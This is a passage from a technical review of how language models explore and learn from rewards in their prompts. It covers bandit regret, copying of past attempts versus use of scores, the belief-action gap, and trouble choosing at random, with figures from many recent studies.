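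They used this training on transformers, the type of network behind language models, but not on GPT-4 itself. On the noisy alternating losses, the trained networks had exponents of 0.75 and 0.55. Their second statistical check, for a steady fall in average regret, did not confirm the improvement. It is also unclear how much such training would help with exploration. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on bandit problems had lower regret than before training but abandoned the best option more often.

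### Does the failure persist in reasoning models?

Language models still have some difficulty learning from the results of their actions. Models that reason at length before answering are much better at drawing conclusions from the rewards in the prompt, but they have improved less at deciding what to try next.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how well players choose actions and how well they interpret the results. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then names the odd one out. To score the presses alone, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would name the right button after seeing the results of the model's presses. The loss from poor sampling is the gap between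 that accuracy and the best possible play, and the loss from poor inference is the gap between that accuracy and the accuracy of the model's actual answers.

Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by 3.0. With it, several models drew conclusions at least as well as the 46 human players, but every model still chose its presses less well than the humans. The best models matched the humans' overall success rate of about 61%, while perfect play would reach 68%.

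In the experiment, models also gained more from additional evidence when they reasoned at greater length. The longest games put thirteen more results in the prompt than the shortest. With extended reasoning, success was an average of 40 points higher in the longest games than in the shortest. The difference was about 11 points for models that wrote only a brief chain of reasoning and about 3 points for models that answered at once.

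Reasoning can improve exploration too, at least in simple settings. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play the same games, and used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each player favoured options because their value was uncertain. In a game with two options and ten rounds, o3-mini with high reasoning effort favoured uncertain options more strongly than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the human level. In a game with four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds, both models favoured uncertain options far less than people did, even with more reasoning, although their regret was comparable to people's in some versions of the game.

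Results on other tasks are similar. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on an open-ended game of combining elements, in which DeepSeek-R1 almost matched human players and o1 did better still. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that R1 improved every agent tested on a combination lock and on Wordle. But the best ordinary agents with R1 did not significantly outperform GPT-4o carrying out the steps of an explicit exploration algorithm.

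Even GPT-5 still often commits to one option too early when the prompt summarizes its past results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt showed how often the model had used each helper and how well each had done. In 30 games of 50 rounds, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one helper within the first few rounds, and in many games it was the worse one. Some wrong choices were inevitable, because 50 rounds are too few to separate 60% from 50% with confidence. But UCB chose the better helper in most rounds, and the language models often stopped trying the other helper long before the results could justify it.

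Recent models find the better option when the difference between options is large. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose the better option in 95% to 98% of rounds at conservative settings. When two options were equally good, the same models often developed a lasting preference for one that had won early.

Small models still fail in the original way. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of bandit for 500 rounds. At ordinary settings, 85% to 90% of runs had a suffix failure, compared with about 47% for the greedy rule. Making the model's output much more random removed the suffix failures and cut regret from about 90 points to 35, which was still twice that of UCB.

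The names of the options can also influence a model's choices more than the rewards do. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options and a regret scale from 0, for always choosing the best, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored about 0.15, the same as UCB. When the worst option was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B scored between 0.71 and 0.90. Gemini was misled much less, scoring between 0.17 and 0.27. OLMo 3.1, another open model, scored 1.00 in one version of the game, choosing the worst option in every round of every run. The rewards in these games had no noise, so trying another option once would have shown that the label was false.

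The most recent test, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), simulated a laboratory searching 160,000 protein-like candidates for the best one. An agent could order 60 slightly noisy measurements, each of either a new candidate or one it had already tested. The harness showed it the full record before each round. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies spent 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 75% and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 91%, so they tested few new candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 14% and often picked a winner it had measured only once. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, came closest to the scripts.

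All five models tested ended with a better candidate than the one they started from, but all five did worse than a script that tries small changes to the best candidate it has found. The starting candidate had a value of 6.87, the models' final picks averaged 7.62 to 7.76, and the script's averaged 7.87. Karim and Keon also gave the three models that repeated the most tests a running summary of their measurements, similar to the summary that had helped GPT-4. The summary changed the share of repeated tests by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models, which suggests that they had trouble generating new candidates rather than keeping track of their results.

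## Do models use the reward, or copy what the prompt shows them?

In a simple bandit problem, only the rewards distinguish the buttons, so GPT-5-mini's perfect record in Harris and Slivkins' test shows that a capable model can use rewards. Results from longer tasks are harder to interpret because the prompt also contains the model's earlier attempts, such as whole programs or long series of actions. The model might improve after reading these attempts even if it ignored their scores.

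The term "in-context reinforcement learning" fits if high scores lead the model to build on an attempt and low scores lead it to try something else. If the attempts help regardless of their scores, the improvement is closer to ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up the format and content of examples in its prompt. Two papers with similar experiments reach opposite conclusions.

### Putting scores in the prompt

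In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a frozen model the same task repeatedly. The first prompt contained only the task. After each attempt, the harness added the attempt and its score, labelled "Reward", to the prompt, but no written criticism. Later prompts alternated between asking for a response completely different from the earlier ones and asking for one that would score higher. In a variant, the model chose which of the two to do.

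In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. In ScienceWorld, a text game, GPT-4.1 mini carried out school science experiments and could earn up to 100 points for reaching intermediate goals. The table compares the method with independent attempts and with Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods in which the model writes comments on its own attempts.

| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average points |
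|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Scores in prompt, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Scores in prompt, model decides | 84% | 87 |

These figures use the best attempt at each task, out of 50 attempts in the Game of 24. Independent attempts are given the same number of tries, so getting lucky over many tries can't explain the rise from 49% to 90%.

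However, the reward in the Game of 24 came from GPT-4.1 itself, not from the environment. The model gave each of its steps 0, 1 or 3 points according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. It also scored its own work in a creative writing task, where a separate automated judge preferred the results to Reflexion's 59% of the time. In ScienceWorld, the game supplied the reward, and the method beat the best alternative by 5 points.

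Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and when they left out the rewards and only asked for new responses. Neither change isolates the effect of the reward, because a row of zeros implies that every attempt failed, and the version without rewards also dropped the request for a higher score.

A better test used 30 scientific papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training ended. The model had to reproduce each paper's abstract from the title alone. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, and the two methods with self-written comments reached 0.45 and 0.46. With scores in the prompt, the model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds.

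This is the paper's strongest evidence that a model can learn from a numerical score, because the score was the model's only information about the hidden text. But the score measured recall, which does not penalise extra words, so the model could also have raised it by writing longer abstracts. Song and colleagues did not repeat the test with false scores, which would have shown whether the model learned from the real ones.

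They also examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that control how much each part of the prompt influences what the model writes next. When they randomly assigned high and low rewards to past texts, 29% of 2,048 heads responded significantly to the difference, versus about 5% expected by chance. The reward evidently affects the model's internal processing, though it may not affect what the model does.

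### Changing the scores

Kwon and colleagues later ran the missing control. Their main experiment used Qwen3.5-9B on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed. The agent had 10 episodes per task in ScienceWorld and 50 in the programming benchmarks, where each prompt showed up to ten past attempts. Only the scores differed between conditions:

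- True: each attempt appears with the reward it earned.
- Flipped: a reward r becomes r_max − r + r_min, so the best possible score turns into the worst and vice versa.
- Random: each score is a random draw from the rewards that actually occurred.
- None: the attempts appear without scores.

Another agent saw no past attempts. If the model learned like a reinforcement learning algorithm, flipped rewards should steer it towards its worst attempts, so it should do no better than the agent that saw no past attempts.

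Instead, it did much better than that agent on all three benchmarks. Flipping the rewards lowered the scores slightly in the programming tasks, while randomizing or removing them made no detectable difference. A moderate effect is still possible. In HumanEval+, the final share of tests passed was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with none (95% confidence interval −5.6 to +13.0).

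Each agent's memory fills with its own attempts, so the prompts in this experiment gradually came to differ in more than their scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every condition showed the same five attempts. They tested six models on 60 programming tasks each, giving 360 model-task pairs. "Reward-sensitive" means the model did better with true rewards than with flipped rewards, random rewards or no memory. "Reward-agnostic" means true rewards beat having no memory but did not beat both kinds of false reward.

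| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

The commercial models benefited from past attempts far more often than the small open ones, but hardly ever because of the reward.

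The figure of 14 exaggerates the evidence against the reward, however, because ties count as reward-agnostic. If the three kinds of reward worked equally well and never tied, true rewards would come out on top in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. The actual count is much lower, which suggests that ties were common. A task that a model solves under every condition provides no evidence about whether the reward matters. In the first experiment, where memory accumulated, up to half of the improvements on a benchmark were reward-sensitive, although chance would account for many of those too.

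True rewards may still be useful to a model that also improves with false ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies models that improve when their weights are trained on random rewards, and nobody concludes from such cases that training on true rewards has no effect.

### How much of the output is copied

Kwon and colleagues also measured copying directly. They showed Qwen3.5-9B ten of its earlier programs for a task, sampled 500 new ones, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten, ignoring differences such as spacing.

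| Prompt | Matches any of the ten | Matches the worst | Matches the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 16.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The first row is above zero because the model often writes the same program again even when it can't see its earlier attempts. Showing the attempts roughly doubled the rate of repeats. Marking all ten as complete failures only lowered it to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at 30%. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found the same tendency in other agents, which follow past runs retrieved from memory and so repeat errors from those runs in new tasks.

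To compare the effect of the reward with the effect of the attempt itself, Kwon and colleagues used the model's probabilities. For an attempt τ in a memory M, they calculated

Δ(τ) = log π(τ | q, M) − log π(τ | q, M without τ)

where q is the task and the log-probabilities are averages per token. For the worst attempt, shown without rewards, Δ was 0.416, so seeing the attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding rewards changed Δ by at most 0.058, when the worst attempt carried the score of the best. Dividing 0.058 by 0.416 gives their estimate that the reward has about 14% of the effect of the trajectory.

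That percentage depends on the comparison. Δ was 0.360 with the true reward and 0.474 with the flipped one, and the difference of 0.114 is 27% of the trajectory's effect. The reward looks even more important in the copying rates. Without rewards, the model copied its worst attempt more often than its best, and true rewards reversed the order. Seeing its best attempt made the model reproduce it 0.7 percentage points more often, and adding true rewards raised the rate by another 1.2 points.

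Copying also can't explain everything the model writes, because about two thirds of the new programs matched none of the ten attempts. A reward could influence these programs without changing the copying rate.

### Scrambled attempts

Kwon and colleagues then altered the attempts in the prompt to test which features helped. On MBPP+, they shuffled the lines of the programs, interleaved lines from two programs, or inserted a stray token that caused a syntax error. The average reward with these damaged attempts was between 0.242 and 0.251, compared with 0.245 for intact ones. Using attempts at a different task reduced it to 0.122, and using random pieces of code reduced it to 0.102. They conclude that the model relies on the surface form of relevant attempts rather than their meaning.

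The programming results support a weaker conclusion, that the attempts don't have to be correct or have their lines in order. A program with shuffled lines still contains its formulas, conditions and function names, so it keeps much of its meaning. Shuffling may also matter less to a model that can work out the right order.

The ScienceWorld results are even less informative. The model averaged −42.2 when the prompt showed intact attempts, −38.6 when they were shuffled, and −39.7 when they were interleaved. Attempts at a different task led to about the same score as intact ones, −43.0, so the intact attempts gave no measurable advantage that scrambling could remove. The averages are negative because the model can lose 100 points for a serious mistake. With scores this low, probably few of its attempts were worth imitating.

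### Feedback that is not a number

Some feedback remains even when the reward is deleted. A failed answer in the Game of 24 might end in "= 63", which is clearly wrong even without a score. A ScienceWorld trajectory includes the game's replies, such as a message that no known action matches the command. A capable model can also find the bug in a failed program. Such a model could learn from its mistakes in all four of Kwon and colleagues' conditions. It might even do well with flipped rewards because it can see that they are wrong.

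*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that a number also contains less information than a good failure message. If a program passes seven of ten tests, a reward of 0.7 fits 120 possible sets of three failed tests. A message can identify the failed tests and show what the program returned. The extra detail did not help Verma's smallest model, but some models can learn even newly invented rules from textual feedback.

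Kwon and colleagues' supplementary results suggest that wording matters. In ScienceWorld, they replaced the numbers with four labels from "failure" to "success". True labels worked about as well as true numbers, but flipping the labels clearly hurt performance, whereas flipping the numbers had made no visible difference. The labels contained less detail than the numbers, so they must have been easier for the model to use. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), even a written verdict of right or wrong helped models correct some answers to problems they had repeatedly failed after training on numerical rewards.

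In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) also found a larger effect in an earlier flipped-reward test, which gave feedback in sentences. They had Llama 3.1 8B sort thousands of customer queries from Banking77 (77 categories) and CLINC150 (150 categories) without a list of the categories. Each prompt contained a random tenth of the model's past answers, each with a sentence stating whether it was right.

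| Past answers in the prompt | Banking77, final accuracy | CLINC150, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| All, with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All, without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All, with inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Correct answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

In the table, 38% to 60% of the improvement remained without true feedback, though Monea and colleagues call these gains negligible. Past answers alone helped, and adding true feedback roughly doubled the gain.

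The best results came from showing only correct answers. In that setup, the harness uses the reward to select the examples, and the model only has to imitate them. This worked even when Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless labels, so that general knowledge could not help. Accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2% to 45%, but it stayed at 2% when the prompt also included the wrong answers. Copying can therefore produce real learning if the harness selects the examples, but an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble selecting them itself.

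### Does the finding extend to larger models?

Kwon and colleagues' copying and scrambling tests all used one model with 9 billion parameters. It was instructed to return only code or a single action, so it could not reason in writing about past scores. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini did reason before answering, but only in the experiment with many apparent ties. The paper lists models with more than 100 billion parameters as untested.

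In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested language models on a small game. The player goes left or right to reach one of two places, then goes left or right again and receives a numerical reward. Over 30 episodes, the first seven with random moves, Llama 3 70B often found the best route, while the 8B version did no better than chance. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, predicted the larger model's choices best, while a formula that repeats past actions predicted them worse than chance.

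Q-learning adjusts its value estimates by the temporal difference error,

δ = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)

which is the gap between what the agent expected and what it got, counting the prospects in the new situation s′. Demircan and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside Llama that rose and fell with δ (a correlation of 0.58). Switching the pattern off made the model play worse, which is evidence that it was using the rewards. Similarly, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that a simple reinforcement learning algorithm approximates models' choices in bandit problems. These games have very short trajectories, though, so there is little in the prompt to copy besides the actions.

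Research on in-context learning has had a similar dispute. Kwon and colleagues compare their results with a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that models learn from examples almost as well when the labels are random. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that large models can follow flipped labels against their own prior, while small ones mostly can't. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms the limit for small models, which gave the flipped label about half the time in two-way tasks, no better than guessing. Training also matters. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reported that training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to follow flipped labels, and further training on arbitrary labels restored it.

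Copying depends on training as well. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of the models' earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and this held even for models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers at all. That keeps them from copying past mistakes, but it does not show that they can learn from them. Similarly, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that in bandits, a larger model avoided simply repeating its most frequent action but explored too little.

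The term "in-context reinforcement learning" therefore suits some cases better than others. *Agentic Large Language Models* still uses it for Song and colleagues' method, but adds "apparent" in brackets before "reinforcement learning".

### An experiment that could decide

To determine whether the strongest models use the reward or copy the prompt, researchers need tasks in which only the reward shows which attempts were good. Li and colleagues' games could be adapted for this because their hidden rules often contradict common sense. In 10 of the 20 game templates, the characters or layout also change between episodes while the core rule stays the same, so copying an earlier sequence of actions would not be enough.

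The model would receive a fixed set of good and bad past episodes. Every reply that reveals the outcome would be removed, so that only the final scores show how each episode went. Different runs would show the same episodes with true, flipped, random or no scores. The model would then play a new version of the game without further feedback. It would need to be a game the model sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so that the runs don't tie.

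If the model uses the reward, true scores should give the best results. Flipped scores should give the worst, below those of an agent with no memory, because the model would infer the opposite of the real rule. Since the rules are invented, it would have no grounds for rejecting the false scores. If the model only copies, all four conditions should give about the same results.

A second round could replace the scores with written failure messages, and the flipped scores with messages from the wrong episodes. If true messages helped but true scores did not, the model's difficulty would be with learning from numbers rather than from feedback in general.

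## Why do models settle early and repeat actions that failed?

A failed action often leaves the environment unchanged, so the model still has the same reasons to choose it. For example, if a model tries to clean a cloth without being at the sink, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", and the cloth, the room and the goal stay the same. Only the record of the failure counts against trying again, and a model that gives this record too little weight will repeat the action. A model will also stop trying other actions if it gives too much weight to an early success.

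Some of the explanations researchers have offered concern how the model turns what it knows into a choice, others concern false or missing beliefs about the environment, and one concerns what a model learns from text about actions in general. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions about whether a larger model or longer reasoning should help.

### Greediness

Schmied and colleagues give the most detailed diagnosis in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They tested Gemma 2, an open model from Google, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each version played 64 bandit games of 50 rounds, with 10 or 20 coloured buttons. The researchers listed past presses and their rewards in the prompt and asked the model to reason briefly before its next choice.

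Schmied and colleagues measured coverage, the share of buttons that the model pressed at least once. With 10 buttons, the smallest model covered 40% and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three covered only about 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models covered 45%. Coverage stopped rising after about ten rounds, even when the smallest and largest models played for 100 rounds.

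In this failure, called greediness, the model picks the best of the few buttons it has tried and ignores the rest. One experiment supports this description well. When the harness made the model press every button once before choosing freely, performance improved greatly, and the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched the bandit algorithm UCB. This shows that the model could use the results of trying every button, even though it did not try them all on its own.

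However, greediness describes the behaviour more than its cause. A simple attraction to high rewards would not explain why the behaviour also depends on the names of the buttons, which should be irrelevant. When the buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the largest model's coverage rose to almost 90% of 10 buttons and 60% of 20.

Leaving buttons untried isn't always a mistake, either. Fifty rounds are too few to learn much about 20 noisy buttons, and in those games the two larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB. The most striking figure, 55% of options never tried, comes from this setting, where trying everything was least worthwhile, so the figures for 10 buttons are better evidence of a real failure.

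Other model families behaved similarly. With 20 buttons, the highest coverage was 65% for Llama 3 and 35% for Qwen2.5. Larger models did not always cover more. With 10 buttons, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters covered more than the one with 14 billion.

### Frequency bias

A model may also repeat an action simply because the action appears many times in its prompt. To test this, Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. They then calculated the probability Gemma 2 assigned each of the ten buttons.

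They sorted the choices into "greedy" (the best button in the history), "frequent" (the most common button) and "other". A button that was both best and most common counted as greedy, so a model that made a "frequent" choice had always passed over a better button shown in the prompt. The smallest model made the frequent choice 96% of the time and became more certain as the repetitions increased. The largest made it only 14% of the time and became less certain with more repetitions, but it strongly favored the greedy choice.

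Earlier research had found the same habit in small networks trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Schmied and colleagues suggest the habit comes from training on text or from a lack of ability in small models. The result also fits the copying that Kwon and colleagues measured in longer tasks. But a history with 100 identical presses in a row is artificial, and the test cannot measure how often this bias causes failures in ordinary play. The bias can't be the main cause of the largest Gemma model's failures.

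### Knowing the right action and choosing another

The third failure in the diagnosis is a gap between knowing which action is best and taking it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button to which the model gave the highest score also had the highest true score. The table shows the results as percentages of all steps.

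| Model's calculation | Chose the best button tried so far | Chose UCB's button | Chose another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The model's calculation was right at about 90% of steps according to these figures, or 87% according to the paper's text. When it was right, the model still made the greedy choice 64% of the time (58.1 of 90.3) and followed the calculation only 24% of the time.

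The paper treats this gap as separate from greediness, but its way of sorting choices suggests that the two overlap almost completely. A choice counted as greedy only if it differed from UCB's. UCB gives untried buttons an infinite score, so it always picks one if any remain. Once the model has tried every button, UCB's choice is the best button tried so far, so a greedy mistake is impossible. All the greedy mistakes in the table therefore happened while at least one button was untried.

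This also makes the "knowing" less impressive, because at those steps the model only had to see that an untried button ranks above all others, not compare close scores correctly. It wrote this down but still pressed a familiar button. Schmied and colleagues got similar results with prompts that stressed the point, including hints that an infinite score always wins.

Smaller models may fail to reason correctly in the first place. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly at only 13.7% of steps. When it did reason correctly, it acted on that reasoning 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% that random choice would give.

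### The gap in the models of 2026

Current models still have trouble turning a correct diagnosis into a good action. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models could not directly observe six conditions, including port congestion, a supplier's health and demand. Each week, the model received noisy signs of these conditions, wrote down its diagnosis and placed an order.

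Deb and Krishnan scored the costs against two benchmarks. A simple rule that ignores the signs and always orders up to the same stock level scores 0. A program that calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the same weekly information and then picks the cheapest of several responses scores 1.

Each of the four models named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23. Two of them did worse than the rule that ignores the signs, even though they named the problems slightly faster than the other two.

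The models sometimes did too little to prevent shortages and sometimes too much. In games with long port congestion, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the difficult weeks that it had diagnosed correctly, partly because the weeks bad enough to notice were also the hardest to handle. But the two lowest-scoring models ran out least often. Their records suggest they overpaid for protection, for example by spending more on a response than the problem would have cost. Overpaying is a different failure from sticking with a familiar option.

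A model can also identify a problem without identifying the right response. During long congestion, stopping orders until the port clears is expensive, though it seems sensible, because orders placed during the congestion arrive as it ends. The comparison program had the exact odds of each condition starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. Some of the gap may therefore come from information the models lacked rather than a failure to act on what they had.

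Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for the gap inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, walk through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. If V(s, a) is the value of the situation that action a leads to from s, the gap for a chosen action a is

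R = maxₐ′ E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

where E averages over the situations that the model might believe it is in. R is zero if the model chose the best action according to its own beliefs and values.

The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning to 0.268 after it reasoned. The estimate of the model's position became less precise after reasoning, so a clearer picture of the grid does not explain the improvement. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still tried to walk that way.

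The exact figures are uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's choices in new situations only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among the four possible actions would be right 25% of the time. Errors in the inferred values could account for much of the gap measured before reasoning. The model also had no record of its earlier moves, so the experiment tests whether it acts on information it already has, not whether it learns from feedback.

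The same experiment shows that a model can also settle early within a single decision. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose an action each time. The preferred action changed six times on average, but in the median case it was final about halfway through. When the model stated its decision in words, the forced choice had nearly always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. Much of the later reasoning therefore did not change the action.

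### Trouble choosing at random

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why models can know what to do and still not do it. Many good strategies require some randomness, such as trying each of four options a quarter of the time. A program can use a random number generator for this, but a language model has to make its word probabilities match the intended action probabilities, and the paper found that models do this badly.

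In one test, three recent Gemini models had to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, chosen with equal probability. If a model does this perfectly, an attacker who knows its habits succeeds 75% of the time. The models almost never inspected one of the four, so the attacker could succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time. Larger models, different randomness settings and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

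The later stages of training seem to make this problem worse. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, the finished version of Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits. The version without those stages gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

This could explain why a model that should vary its choices keeps making the same one. There is a small sign of it in the Gemma experiments, where many games began with an invalid reply that gave "random" as the action, as if the harness would make the choice. (It did: the harness replaced invalid replies with random presses.)

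But difficulty with randomness can't explain the gap that Schmied and colleagues measured, because UCB involves no random choices. Most of Gu and colleagues' tests used separate requests with no history. When the prompt listed all the previous picks, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose digits fairly evenly. A model playing a bandit normally has such a list, so randomness may be less of a problem in that setting. If randomness is the obstacle, a simple remedy is for the harness to supply a random number, which the strongest models could turn into a suitable choice.

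### Wrong beliefs that go unchecked

A model can also act sensibly on a false belief. Suppose a simulated microwave works only after the player unplugs the toaster. A model with ordinary knowledge of kitchens will put a potato in the microwave, try to heat it and get the reply "Nothing happens". The reply does not show which belief is wrong. The model may try again, reopen the door or look for another potato, all of which make sense in a normal kitchen.

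Feedback can correct such a belief only if the model does something that reveals the unusual rule. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much models discover when they have no task. They asked each model to explore ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft (a crafting game with hidden recipes) freely for up to 100 steps. Each environment had a list of things worth finding, such as places, important objects and possible actions, and a model's score was the share of the list it found.

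Each model also summarised what it had learned, and the same small agent, Qwen3-4B, received the summary before attempting the tasks. The last column shows how the summary changed the agent's success rate.

| Explorer | Share of the list found | Change in the small agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | −2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | −1.7 points |
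| GPT-4.1 | 49% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | +8.6 points |

The small models found so little that their summaries were slightly harmful. Stopping early explains only part of the difference. GPT-4.1 used just 25 to 51 of its 100 steps on average, but in ScienceWorld, Llama and Claude Opus 4.5 both used about 98 steps, and Llama found 34% of the list while Claude found 89%.

Ye and colleagues attribute the low scores to acting on prior knowledge too soon. The test does not show this directly, because it did not measure the models' beliefs. The test also had no task or reward, so greedy pursuit of reward cannot explain why the small models explored so little. Ye and colleagues observed that these models often got stuck in loops or stopped.

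Better evidence for false beliefs comes from altered versions of ALFWorld. Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what an action requires and added distracting items. An agent trained only to complete tasks did much worse in these versions than in the normal one. What it had learned suited the normal version, and it did not discover the changes quickly enough.

Such training can make exploration worse. It lowered the share of the list that Qwen2.5-7B found from 22% to 13%, and the share that Qwen3-4B found from 29% to 19%. In failed attempts at tasks, 63% of the actions of an agent trained this way were repeats, often of an invalid action, and the agent never recovered from an error. An agent whose training also rewarded exploration repeated 25% of its actions and recovered from errors in 20% of cases. How often an agent repeats failed actions therefore depends partly on what its training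 rewarded.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model can misread feedback even if it has learned perfectly from its training data. This happens when the people in the data knew something that the data does not show.

Suppose there are two boxes, A and B, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The good box gives a prize 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The training data come from an expert who knows which box is good and picks it 90% of the time. A model trained on this data will correctly treat the expert's choice of A as strong evidence that A is good.

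Now the model has to play. It has no idea which box is good, picks A and gets nothing. A correct learner considers only the result. An empty box has a probability of 0.2 if A is good and 0.8 if A is bad, so the belief that A is good falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

A mistaken learner also counts the choice of A as evidence, as if the expert had made it:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%

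The mistaken learner started at 50%, so the failure has made it more confident in A. If it then picks as the expert would, it chooses A again with a probability of about 65%, compared with 26% for the correct learner. Further failures make things worse:

| Failures with A in a row | Correct belief that A is good | Mistaken belief that A is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 69% |
| 2 | 6% | 84% |
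| 3 | 2% | 92% |

Each pick multiplies the mistaken learner's odds on A by 9, and each failure divides them by only 4. The general formulas show the same difference. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, then

- mistaken: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means the learner chose the action itself, without knowing θ. The choice therefore carries no information about θ, so the term P(a | θ) must be dropped. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of keeping it a self-delusion.

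They demonstrated it with a five-armed bandit and an expert who usually picks the best arm. In three runs of 20 rounds, the mistaken learner mostly repeated its earlier choices, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. By the end of all three runs, the correct learner was mostly choosing the best arm. However, both learners were exact probability calculations, not language models.

The argument applies well to language models because much text comes from people who know more than they write down. The author of a game walkthrough, for instance, already knows where the treasure is. When a model's own moves appear in its prompt, they look much like such an author's moves.

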